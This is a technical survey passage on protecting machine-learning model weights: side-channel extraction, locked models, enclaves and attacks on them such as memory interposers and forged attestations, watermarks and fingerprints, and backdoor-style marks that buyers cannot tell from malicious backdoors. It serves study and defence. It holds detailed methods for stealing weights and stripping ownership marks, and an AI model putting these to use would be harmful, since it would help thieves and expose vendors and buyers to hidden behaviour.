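An attacker who can't read the memory may still learn about the model's architecture through a side channel such as memory traffic. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues watched the connection between a processor and its memory. Encryption hid an enclave's data but not the addresses, so they could see which locations the processor used. They weren't studying neural networks specifically. But a network usually runs its layers in a fixed order, and each layer reads its own block of weights, so the addresses could reveal how many layers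 there are and roughly how large each one is.

Power use can reveal the weights themselves. A processor tends to use slightly more power when the numbers it handles contain more 1s in binary. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a weight is 3 or 4, and can choose the inputs that the processor multiplies by it:

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s | Product if the weight is 4 | Number of 1s |
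|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 28 | 3 |

If the processor uses the most power on the input 5, the weight is more likely to be 3. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker needs many more of them. But the attacker can work on one weight at a time, and an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. A network with 280,000 weights therefore requires comparing about 72 million guesses with the recordings, which is easy for a computer. The attacker has to work through the layers in order, because predicting a layer's power use requires knowing its inputs.

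A vendor that forbids power measurements to protect its weights also rules out integrity checks such as Michscan.

### Locked models

A *locked model* gives correct answers only when the input contains a secret pattern. The vendor can leave the weights readable, so the device has nothing to decrypt and the model runs at almost full speed. The lock works like a backdoor in reverse, because the pattern turns the correct behaviour on.

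Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, trained networks on images with a small added pattern and the correct label, and on images with no pattern and a false label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network was 89.5% accurate with the pattern and 10.2% accurate without it, about the same as guessing. The method worked less well on German traffic signs. The versions that locked the network tightly reduced accuracy for legitimate users, who add the pattern, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Another version reduced it by only about two points, but was still right nearly half the time without the pattern.

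*Model Copyright Protection in Buyer-Seller Environment* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a later design that spreads a faint pattern, derived from a 256-bit key, over the whole image. Before locking, ResNet18, a common image network, was 92.7% accurate on CIFAR-10. The locked versions were between 90% and 94% accurate with the key and below 15% without it.

Guo and colleagues also attacked their own lock. When they gave an attacker the full training set and 1,000 rounds of retraining, accuracy stayed below 80%. They then searched for a pattern that would open the lock. The search reached almost 75% accuracy on networks trained to avoid the correct answer whenever the key was missing. Its accuracy stayed below 20% on networks trained on shuffled labels, but those networks did not always withstand retraining.

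They counted an attack as a failure if the resulting model's accuracy was more than ten points below the original's. This standard favors the lock, since a free model that is right almost 80% of the time could still be useful. But the retraining test assumes the attacker has the full training set, which most thieves wouldn't have and which would be enough to train a new model.

The lock is meant to stop thieves who don't have the key, not the buyer, who needs it to use the model. A sealed device could add the pattern to each input, but because the pattern is always the same, anyone who saw one input before and after could recover the pattern by subtracting one from the other.

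### Running the whole model in an enclave

An enclave counters the memory attack by decrypting the weights only in memory that the device's operating system can't read. VanNostrand and colleagues worked out how to do this with TrustZone, a security feature in the processors of most phones. TrustZone divides the processor's work and memory into a "normal world", which holds the operating system and ordinary apps, and a "secure world".

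Memory was the main obstacle. The software they used, OP-TEE, gave protected programs only about 7 MB, while MobileNet-v2, an image network designed for phones, needed 630 MB. Their simplest solution handles one layer at a time:

1. Load the encrypted weights of one layer into memory that both worlds can use.
2. Decrypt them inside the secure world and calculate the layer's outputs.
3. Keep the outputs, discard the weights and load the next layer.

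The enclave then needs room only for the largest layer. At four bytes per weight, a layer connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others takes 4 MB, which fits. A layer connecting 2,000 to 2,000 takes 16 MB, so the enclave would have to process the neurons in smaller groups, such as four groups of 500. But the device has to decrypt every layer each time it runs the model, not just once when the model loads.

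A device that supports TrustZone may still not protect the model. OP-TEE officially supports the Raspberry Pi 3, even though that board lacks the component that separates the secure world's memory from the normal world's.

A heart model with 280,000 weights of 8 bits each takes up 0.28 MB, so it would easily fit in the enclave. But the microcontroller in Paul and Zuzak's experiments has no TrustZone, so the vendor would need a different chip. Even then, the design wouldn't cover hardware attacks or side channels.

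Larger networks run too slowly in this kind of enclave. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at up to 50 times. This is partly because such enclaves can't easily use graphics processors, which 54% of the machine-learning apps in Sun and colleagues' survey relied on for speed.

### Splitting a model between an enclave and a fast processor

To avoid this slowdown, a vendor can keep part of the model in the enclave and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. The buyer can read the part outside the enclave, so this design protects the model only if that part reveals little about it.

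Zhang and colleagues tested five published designs on image networks. Their attacker started with a public model of the same architecture and copied into it every weight it could read from the buyer's machine. It then trained this copy on the original model's answers to queries, which numbered fewer than 1% of the training examples. The table gives the copy's accuracy as a multiple of what the same attacker achieved when the enclave held the whole model and revealed only the top answer.

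| Design | What the enclave protects | Relative accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps; other layers disguised | 4.28 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights, and non-linear steps | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; others rescaled | 3.76 |
| Whole model in the enclave | Everything | 1.00 |

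For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the original model was 95.9% accurate. When only the last layer was in the enclave, the attacker could still make a copy that was 87.6% accurate, compared with 19.9% when the whole model was in the enclave. The 19.9% figure is low partly because the attacker could make few queries. An attacker who could make more would probably do better, even against a perfect enclave.

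### Why the exposed part gives away the rest

These attacks work so well because many vendors start from a public model and fine-tune it. The vendor's weights are then

$$W = W_{\text{public}} + \Delta W$$

where $\Delta W$ is usually small. If the enclave hides one layer in five, the buyer can read the other four exactly and fill the gap with the public model's version of the missing layer, which is already close. A little training on the model's answers then corrects much of the difference.

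The buyer can't use this shortcut if the vendor trained its model from scratch, because the buyer has no similar public weights to put in place of the hidden layers. The buyer still has exact copies of the exposed layers.

Moving more of the model into the enclave helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much is enough. When they protected the last layers of AlexNet, an older image network, they had to run 100% of the computation inside the enclave to match the security of a full enclave on one set of photographs, and 39% on another. A vendor would have to attack its own model to find out how much to protect, and might have to repeat the test after retraining it.

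Their alternative, TEESlice, separates the public and private parts before training. The vendor leaves the public model's weights unchanged and trains small additional pieces on its private data. The enclave runs these pieces and the non-linear steps, while the rest of the public model runs outside it. TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the older designs' protected computation for similar security, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

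With TEESlice, the buyer can read only weights that were already public. Copies of TEESlice models still scored 1.23 on the scale in the table, slightly above the score for the full enclave. The design works only if the vendor builds on a public model and plans the split from the start.

### Disguising the weights outside the enclave

In other designs, the enclave disguises the weights $W$ as a table $\widetilde W$ before sending them to the graphics processor. The processor multiplies the inputs $X$ by $\widetilde W$, and the enclave corrects the result. Adding a table $R$ of completely random numbers to $W$ would hide the weights well, but to correct the result, the enclave would have to calculate $XR$, which takes as much work as calculating $XW$.

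Designers therefore use disguises that are cheap to undo. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

Here $S$ changes a few scattered entries, $L$ adds a mask with a simple, repetitive structure, $D$ rescales each column, and $\Pi$ shuffles the columns.

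None of these steps fully hides the direction of a column, meaning the proportions between its entries. Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (5, −1), and the vendor's fine-tuned version has (3.1, 4) and (5, −0.8). The enclave doubles the vendor's columns and swaps them, so the buyer sees (10, −1.6) and (6.2, 8). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, where 1 is a perfect match. The column (6.2, 8) has a similarity of 0.9999 with the public column (3, 4) and 0.45 with (5, −1), so the buyer can easily match the columns and undo the swap. *MirageNet* (2026) describes using similarity to public weights in the same way to find and recover disguised weights.

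The masks $S$ and $L$ make this harder but leave most of the information intact. Many designs change $L$, $D$ and $\Pi$ regularly so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long, but this also gives the attacker several disguised versions of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues compared four such versions to work out and remove $L$, then matched the columns to the public model and finished the copy with a small amount of training.

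Their tests covered two language models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the smaller BERT for text and ViT for images. They report that the attack produced close copies of models protected by the earlier schemes. They also propose a stronger disguise that, on average, made the attack about as effective as copying a model from its answers alone. They tested the disguise only against this attack, not against one adapted to it, and don't claim it is secure in general.

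### Reusing secret masks

Another attack doesn't require a public model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies designs that hide the values passing through the network. The enclave adds a random mask $m$ to a list of values $a$, and the graphics processor calculates $(a + m)W$. The enclave then subtracts $mW$ to get $aW$.

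Calculating $mW$ for a new mask would take as much work as the original multiplication, so some designs prepare a small set of masks in advance and store $mW$ for each. Each time the model runs, the enclave mixes the stored masks in random proportions. The mixtures look random but have a pattern that an attacker can find.

Take a design with one stored mask, (1, 2). The enclave multiplies it by a new random number $c$ each time, so the values $(a_1, a_2)$ leave the enclave as $(a_1 + c,\; a_2 + 2c)$. An attacker can double the first number and subtract the second:

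$$2(a_1 + c) - (a_2 + 2c) = 2a_1 - a_2$$

The attacker has removed the mask without knowing $c$. With ten stored masks and thousands of values, an attacker can find many combinations of the values that cancel all ten masks.

Saini and colleagues used this to find the secret order in which one scheme, TransLinkGuard, shuffles a model's weights. Recovering one layer's secrets from LLaMA-3 8B took about six minutes, and they report that the attack scales to a model with 405 billion parameters. Using a fresh mask every time would stop the attack, but the enclave would then have to do the heavy multiplication that the split was meant to avoid.

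### Enclaves on graphics processors

A vendor wouldn't need to split the model if the graphics processor could also protect it. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors support confidential computing, which extends the enclave to the graphics processor. Saini and colleagues say limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators hinder wider use of such hardware.

Typically, the vendor sends the model encrypted and releases the decryption key only after receiving an *attestation*, a statement, signed by the hardware, identifying the code and data loaded into the enclave. This protection relies on the signing key staying inside the hardware. If the buyer gets the signing key, it can sign a false attestation, and the vendor may then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

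### Physical attacks on enclave memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks targeted Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
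|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed memory protected by SGX; also broke SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP machine |

The Battering RAM board behaves like normal memory while the server starts. The attacker then flips a switch, and the board redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, says it needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. It followed BadRAM, an attack from the previous year that used about $10 of equipment. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), an announcement for a talk given in May, confirms that Battering RAM defeats the firmware defences manufacturers introduced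 after BadRAM.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They work because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can learn the ciphertexts of known values and recognise them later. This is difficult with millions of unfamiliar weights, but works well on a cryptographic key when the processor uses it a few bits at a time. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, WireTap extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes.

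In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues then used a stolen Intel key to forge attestations. They passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running programs without enclave protection, partly by presenting another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. The forged Intel attestation made an unprotected machine look genuine, so they didn't need to break into the graphics processor's memory.

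Researchers built the equipment for one attack from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier study had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which a buyer who administers the machine may well have.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Intel and AMD say that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks, though neither disputes the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company therefore plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing processors with a software update.

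This position makes more sense for a public cloud. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes how an enclave can separate the company that runs a chip from the customer whose data is on it. The customer doesn't want the cloud company's software or administrators to read the data, but can usually rely on the company to keep strangers away from the servers.

When a model runs on the buyer's premises, the vendor has to protect it from the buyer, who controls the building, the server and often the operating system. Many enclave designs leave attackers with physical access out of their threat model, although the vendor is worried about just such an attacker. A customer who keeps Google's Gemini on site, for example, has physical possession of the hardware, although TEE.fail tested other products.

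Most hospitals have little reason to solder circuit boards into their servers, and doing so could breach a licence and put patients' data at risk. But a vendor with 1,000 customers has to worry about the least trustworthy of them. A competitor could buy one licence through another company and work on the attack without hurry. Once it has the weights, it can copy them as often as it likes without needing the machine again.

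In small devices, a microcontroller usually keeps its memory on the same chip as the processor, so an attacker can't insert a circuit board between them. Someone holding a device such as a heart monitor can still measure its power use, and may also be able to read the chip through connections left for testing.

Chuang and colleagues report that some users of enclaves have responded by checking where a server is, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in secure locations. A vendor could likewise release its model only to servers in an independent data centre. The buyer would then have no physical access to the machine, but a hospital that wanted a local model to keep its records in the building would have to send them out.

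## How can a vendor prove that a model was copied?

A vendor can show that a suspect model contains secret features of the vendor's model that an unrelated model would almost never have. This evidence is strong if the copier took the weights and changed little, but much weaker if the copier suppressed those features or trained a new model on the original's answers. It helps the vendor only after secrecy has failed, so it does not keep the model confidential. The best-known kind of secret feature is also a backdoor, which conflicts with the buyer's interest in integrity, that is, in a model without hidden behaviour.

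*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) mentions two cases from 2024. In the first, outsiders compared the answers of Llama3-V with those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 and concluded that Llama3-V was an uncredited derivative, which led to its withdrawal. In the second, an anonymous user uploaded miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a company's internal model that it had shared privately with early customers.

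### Watermarks and fingerprints

The vendor can put a watermark into the model, or it can look for an *ownership fingerprint*, a distinctive trait that the model already has. (Papers on language models often call both "fingerprints".)

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues proposed hiding a message in the weights of one layer. The vendor keeps a secret table of random numbers. To read one bit, the vendor multiplies each weight by the matching number in a row of the table and adds the results. A positive sum means 1 and a negative sum means 0. With weights (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) and the row (1, 1, −1), the sum is −0.4, so the bit is 0. During training, an extra term in the loss shifts the weights until every bit matches the message.

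The vendor can read this watermark only with white-box access to the suspect model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds that a thief can easily remove the watermark by shifting the weights or retraining.

In 2018, Adi and colleagues used secret inputs instead. The vendor collects pictures unlike those the model normally sees, gives each a random wrong label, and fine-tunes the model to return those labels. The vendor can later test a suspect model with these pictures through its public interface.

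A vendor can fingerprint an unmarked image classifier by searching for slightly altered pictures that its own model and copies of it misclassify in the same way, but that unrelated models don't. This doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. For language models, the equivalent is a string of tokens that makes the model reply with a chosen number. Such strings look like gibberish, so someone hosting a copy can recognise them and refuse to answer.

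### How strong is the evidence?

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, the vendor has registered 20 secret inputs, and the suspect model gives the preset answer to at least 15. If an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each answer, independently of the others, the probability of this result is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about one in 100 billion. On average, an unrelated model would match two answers.

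A court or arbiter should ask where the one-in-ten figure comes from, because the rate of chance matches depends on how many answers a model can give. Liu and colleagues found that unrelated models they trained matched at most 10% of the preset answers on CIFAR-10 and at most 15% on ten classes from ImageNet, a larger collection. A heart monitor that either sounds an alarm or doesn't has only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time.

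| Chance of matching one answer | Chance of matching at least 15 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10% | One in 100 billion |
| 15% | One in 310 million |
| 50% | One in 48 |

The monitor's vendor would need more inputs. With 100, an unrelated monitor that guessed at random would match at least 75 of the preset answers about once in 3.5 million tries. But a well-designed monitor may instead sound the alarm at any signal it doesn't recognise. If most of the preset answers were "alarm", it would match them without being a copy.

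The calculation also assumes that the 20 answers are independent. If all the pictures contain the same pattern and have the same preset label, an unrelated model may give them all the same answer. In the extreme case, where it always does, the probability that all 20 answers match by chance is one in ten. For language models, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models may answer natural questions identically because they share public knowledge.

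Even if the vendor checked 1,000 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false match would be only about one in 100 million. But this calculation would be invalid if the vendor chose the inputs after seeing the suspect model's answers. An arbiter would also have to rule out innocent explanations for a genuine match, such as both companies having fine-tuned a public model that already carried the mark.

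A vendor that requires 15 matches out of 20 would miss many real copies. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of marked models, the copy that lost the most of its mark still gave 48% of the preset answers on CIFAR-10 and 32% on ImageNet, or about ten and six matches out of 20. Lowering the threshold to ten raises the chance of a false match to one in 140,000, so a vendor that expects copiers to alter the model should register more inputs.

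### What survives on a language model

Early research focused on image classifiers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noted in a 2021 survey that ordinary secret-input watermarks don't carry over to a new model trained on the original's answers. Research has since moved to language models, where a secret input is usually a question with an odd preset reply.

Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning destroy some marks but not others. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) tested a mark that models learn from watermarked training text. When 3.3% of the text carried the mark, it survived every test in Qwen models. In Pythia it disappeared after enough further fine-tuning, and in LLaMA it sometimes disappeared after long fine-tuning or the removal of 40% of the weights. At 6.6%, it remained detectable in every case. The paper counted a mark as detectable when the p-value was below 5%, but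 a vendor using that threshold would wrongly identify one unrelated model in 20 as a copy.

Someone can also merge two models by combining their weights. In the tests in *CTCC* (2025), ProFLingo, a fingerprint for unmarked models, held up better under merging and fine-tuning than under pruning.

Most of these tests don't involve a host who is trying to evade detection. Nasery and colleagues assumed that the host has the weights and knows how the marking method works but doesn't know the secret questions. They attacked ten methods, and for eight of them, every secret question failed to produce the expected reply. The failure rates for the other two were 94% and 65%. The altered models remained useful on ordinary tasks. One of the eight was ImF, which Wu (2025) had presented six months earlier as robust to fine-tuning, merging and attempts to rewrite its answers.

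The simplest attack changes how the host's software picks tokens and leaves the weights alone. Suppose the secret question is "What is the capital of France?" and the preset reply is "Paris". The software discards the few most likely tokens at the start of each reply and picks from the rest, so the answer no longer begins with "Paris". The vendor can respond by accepting the word anywhere in the reply, but this makes accidental matches more likely. A model assigns unusually high probability to a reply it has memorised, so the host can interfere only when the probability is suspiciously high and leave most of the answers customers receive unchanged.

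A host that runs a copied model together with others may be able to suppress the mark without looking for it, because the other models haven't learned the secret replies. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks of this kind.

Distillation is even harder for the vendor to prove, since the copier is unlikely to ask the secret questions. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), five earlier marks failed in every distillation test on a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper's own mark, which ties the signal to a subject area instead of particular questions, passed to the new model if the copier's data included a little material from that area. The result is promising, but it comes from the method's designers and covers one small model.

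### Statistical marks and their cost to the buyer

The method that failed only 65% of the time in Nasery and colleagues' attacks uses a statistical signal spread over many words. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, describe how such a mark works. At each step, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens, a share $\gamma$ of the total, and "red" ones. The vendor trains the model to favour green tokens in one subject or language, such as French. To test a suspect, it collects $L$ tokens of French text, counts the green ones, $N_G$, and calculates

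$$z = \frac{N_G - \gamma L}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)L}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, an unmarked model should produce about 250 green tokens in 1,000. If the suspect model produces 300, $z$ is 3.65, a score that an unmarked model would reach by chance about once in 8,000 tests. With 4,000 tokens and the same share of green ones, $z$ rises to 7.3, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The vendor can make up for a weak mark by asking the suspect model more questions.

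This kind of mark can survive fine-tuning, pruning and rounding of the weights, but it may worsen the text that French-speaking customers get. When Hwang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on French benchmark questions fell only from 64% to 61%, but the score that a language model judge gave to open-ended French writing fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Halving the bonus for green tokens still left the text much worse than the original model's, and halving it again made the mark too weak to detect reliably. They got better text for the same strength of evidence by favouring a green token only when the model already gave it nearly the same probability as the most likely token.

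A buyer that relied on benchmark accuracy would have missed the damage. A French-speaking hospital would need to read some of the model's summaries.

### A different mark for each buyer

If every customer gets the same watermark, the vendor can use it to show that a leaked model is its own, but not to identify which customer's copy was leaked. *DeepMarks* (2018) therefore gives each user a different code, hidden in the weights. If the early customers for miqu-1-70b had received different codes, the owner might have been able to identify the leaked copy.

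Per-buyer marks complicate the integrity checks described earlier. Each buyer's file has a different checksum, so buyers can't compare theirs with each other's or with a single published value. The vendor has to sign every copy separately.

Two buyers can also average their copies, which cancels the marks wherever their codes differ. For example, if the codes are small shifts in four weights, + + − − for one buyer and + − + − for the other, the average is + 0 0 −. A vendor can choose codes so that the part they share still identifies the buyers who colluded.

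*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to trace a leaked model to its buyer using secret questions. The vendor prepares a large pool of questions with secret replies and puts a random 24.3% of them into each buyer's copy. With a pool of 2,048, each copy holds about 500. If three buyers run their copies side by side and release an answer only when all three agree, about $2{,}048 \times 0.243^3 \approx 29$ of the secret replies will get through. Each guilty buyer's copy contains all 29, while an innocent buyer's contains about seven. In the paper's tests, tracing was nearly perfect against several attacks by three colluders once the pool exceeded 2,048 questions.

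*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) reports successfully tracing six colluders in tests with small networks and handwritten digits, even after the colluders heavily pruned the merged model. Those colluders had helped train a shared model rather than bought one. For image generators, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes copies designed so that a merged model doesn't work.

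Even a perfect trace shows only which copy leaked, without establishing who was responsible. If a hospital's copy leaks, the hospital may have been careless, or a contractor may have stolen the file. The vendor also knows every buyer's marks, so the hospital could argue that the vendor's own staff leaked the model.

### False claims of ownership

A thief can add their own watermark to a stolen model and claim to have made it. Both watermarks are then detectable, and testing the model alone can't show whose came first. One traditional way to settle the dispute relies on the fact that only the real owner can produce a version without the other party's watermark. This fails if the thief removed the owner's watermark before adding a new one, a case that *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examined.

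It is better for the vendor to register the model before releasing it, by publishing a timestamped *commitment*. This is a code that binds the vendor to a specific model, secret inputs, preset answers and owner's name without revealing the secrets. Under the rules in *DAWN* (2019), the earlier commitment wins an ownership dispute. In 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

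But an early registration date doesn't prove that the accuser chose the secret inputs honestly. Liu and colleagues played a dishonest accuser who registers adversarial examples that fool many unrelated models in the same way, then waits for a competitor to release a model. On CIFAR-10, a model with a different architecture and training data gave 94.3% of the "secret" answers. The figure was 72.6% on ImageNet and 68.4% for Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition. All three figures exceeded the strictest threshold for Adi and colleagues' watermark.

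A 94.3% match means that about 19 out of 20 answers agreed. The earlier calculation would make it almost certain that the model had been copied, but it had not been. However, the attack needs data similar to the competitor's, so having a rare set of heart recordings might protect a vendor.

An arbiter can guard against false accusations by choosing the secret inputs itself, or by trying the accuser's inputs on unrelated models it has trained. If those models also look stolen, the claim fails. An arbiter that chooses the inputs for a watermark has to do so before the vendor releases the model, even though most models will never be disputed, whereas it can wait for a dispute before choosing the inputs for a fingerprint.

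Training records can support a claim of ownership. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) concedes that a mark alone usually wouldn't establish ownership in a legal or contractual dispute, and suggests adding evidence such as records of training data, computing logs or even electricity bills. Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, propose recording cryptographic commitments to the weights at successive stages of training, with zero-knowledge proofs that each stage followed from the last. This lets a vendor show, without revealing the data, that it trained its own model, but it doesn't show that anyone else's model is a copy.

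### When the watermark is a backdoor

Chandrasekaran and colleagues call secret-input watermarking "fundamentally similar" to backdooring, apart from the intent. A buyer who scans a model for backdoors may therefore detect the watermark but be unable to tell from the scan whether it is harmful.

The vendor can't easily prove to the buyer that a watermark is harmless. If it reveals the secret inputs that trigger the watermark, a dishonest employee of the buyer can filter them out before selling a copy. If it says only that the model contains a harmless watermark, the buyer has to take its word, even though a vendor that had planted something dangerous would say the same.

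Attempts to remove backdoors can also remove evidence of ownership. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes MEraser, a method that erases secret-question marks while keeping the model useful. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) recommends testing marks against techniques for repairing backdoors. A mark that survived them would help the vendor prove ownership, but it would also leave hidden behaviour in the buyer's model.

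Bogdanov and colleagues' undetectable backdoor sharpens this conflict, because they suggest using its hidden vector $z$ as proof of ownership. The vendor reveals $z$, and an arbiter runs the suspect model on $z$ and on an input of all zeros. If the two outputs are almost identical, the claim succeeds. The test takes two queries, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without $z$ can feasibly find a vector that passes, even with all the weights. That rules out the kind of false claim Liu and colleagues demonstrated, at least for the restricted class of networks the theorem covers.

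Once the vendor has revealed $z$, anyone can present it as their own. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing that the vendor knows a suitable $z$ without disclosing it. Bogdanov and colleagues expect such a proof to be practical because the check is simple.

Their theorem shows that nobody can forge the proof, but it doesn't rule out removing the mark. A thief with the weights could add a little random noise to the first layer. In one of the researchers' trials, search algorithms looked for a pair of inputs that end up close together after that layer, without using the secret. By a rough calculation, noise 1% as large as the weights would leave the vendor's two inputs about as close together as the best pair those algorithms found. This would erase the vendor's advantage, probably with little loss of accuracy.

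This mark doesn't set off the scanner, but only because the scanner can't detect it. The buyer is still left with a model that contains a working backdoor for the vendor.

Alternatively, the vendor could deposit a list of its secret inputs and preset answers with an independent body before the sale. That body would check that the inputs lie outside normal use and that the answers are harmless. If the hospital's scanner later found a suspicious signal, the hospital could ask the body whether it was on the list. This works best if the independent body chooses the inputs itself, so that the vendor can't design them. Even then, no one can show that the list is complete. A vendor can avoid this problem by relying on fingerprints of the unmarked model, which add no hidden behaviour.

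## Can the buyer check a model that the vendor keeps secret?

Even if the vendor keeps a model secret, the buyer can check that an answer came from the agreed model and can measure the model's accuracy before paying for it. Neither check rules out a backdoor. That requires someone to examine the weights, and even a skilled examiner can miss a backdoor that the vendor designed to escape detection. This section covers integrity in both senses, that the model is the one agreed on and that it has no hidden behaviour.

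### What an attested enclave shows the buyer

An enclave keeps the vendor's weights secret and can also give the buyer a signed statement of what is running inside it. Suppose the hospital summarises patients' records with a language model on the vendor's server. The check could work as follows:

1. The vendor publishes the program that runs the model, along with a hash of the secret weights.
2. The server's hardware hashes the program as it loads into the enclave. The program then decrypts the weights, hashes them and adds the result to the hardware's record.
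3. The hospital sends a new random number. The hardware signs a report containing this number, both hashes and a public key created inside the enclave.
4. The hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
5. The hospital encrypts its prompts with the enclave's key, so that only the program named in the report can read them.

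The hardware itself usually measures only the software loaded at the start. If the program didn't also hash the weights, the report would show that the right program was running, but not which weights it used.

The hospital learns nothing useful about the weights from their hash, but it does need to read the serving software. Cai and colleagues point out that attestation requires open-source serving software and a way to verify the model's hash. If the software were secret, a match with its expected hash would show only that nobody had changed it, and the software might still rewrite the model's answers.

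The hospital also has to trust the chip makers and whoever has physical possession of the server, because researchers have forged attestations on some processors. This risk falls mainly on the vendor when a sealed model runs in the hospital, and on the hospital when the vendor runs the server.

### What an enclave costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown from confidential computing on B200 graphics processors paired with Intel's TDX. A language model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four processors and about 3% on eight. The loss was much larger with standard software, at 35 to 39% in one single-processor set-up. Every command to the graphics processor passes through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds. Grouping the commands in advance and patching the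 software reduced the loss to under 1%.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from a low figure, and they did not measure how long attestation or starting the enclave takes. Studies of the older H100 processor found larger slowdowns. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which used an H100 rented from Google Cloud, total output fell by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model, and the first word took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. (The paper gives the falls in output as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.) *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a loss of 4 to 8% on the same type of processor.

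Some of this variation depends on how busy the server is. Running an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of output when the server handled one request at a time but only 3% when it handled 64 at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200, and no further slowdown from its additional attestation software. A large remote service might therefore lose only a few per cent, while a hospital with its own lightly used server could lose more.

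### Committing to secret weights

A buyer who doesn't want to rely on a chip maker can ask the vendor for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular answer came from a particular secret model and reveals nothing else. The vendor must first publish a commitment to the weights, which fixes the model that the proof refers to.

One common method, the Pedersen commitment, uses two public numbers $g$ and $h$ in a form of arithmetic where it is easy to raise a number to a power but infeasible to work backwards. Nobody may know how $g$ and $h$ are related. To commit to a weight $w$, the vendor picks a secret random number $r$ and publishes

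$$C = g^{w}h^{r}$$

The random number hides the weight, and the vendor can't feasibly find a different weight that gives the same $C$. The hospital can also calculate with these commitments. For two weights and two inputs that it knows,

$$C_1^{x_1}C_2^{x_2} = g^{\,w_1x_1 + w_2x_2}\;h^{\,r_1x_1 + r_2x_2}$$

This is a commitment to the neuron's weighted sum, and the hospital has obtained it without knowing either weight. If the vendor revealed the sum, the hospital would have a linear equation in the weights, like those Tramèr and colleagues solved to copy models. The vendor therefore keeps the values inside the network secret and proves that each layer's values follow from those of the layer before.

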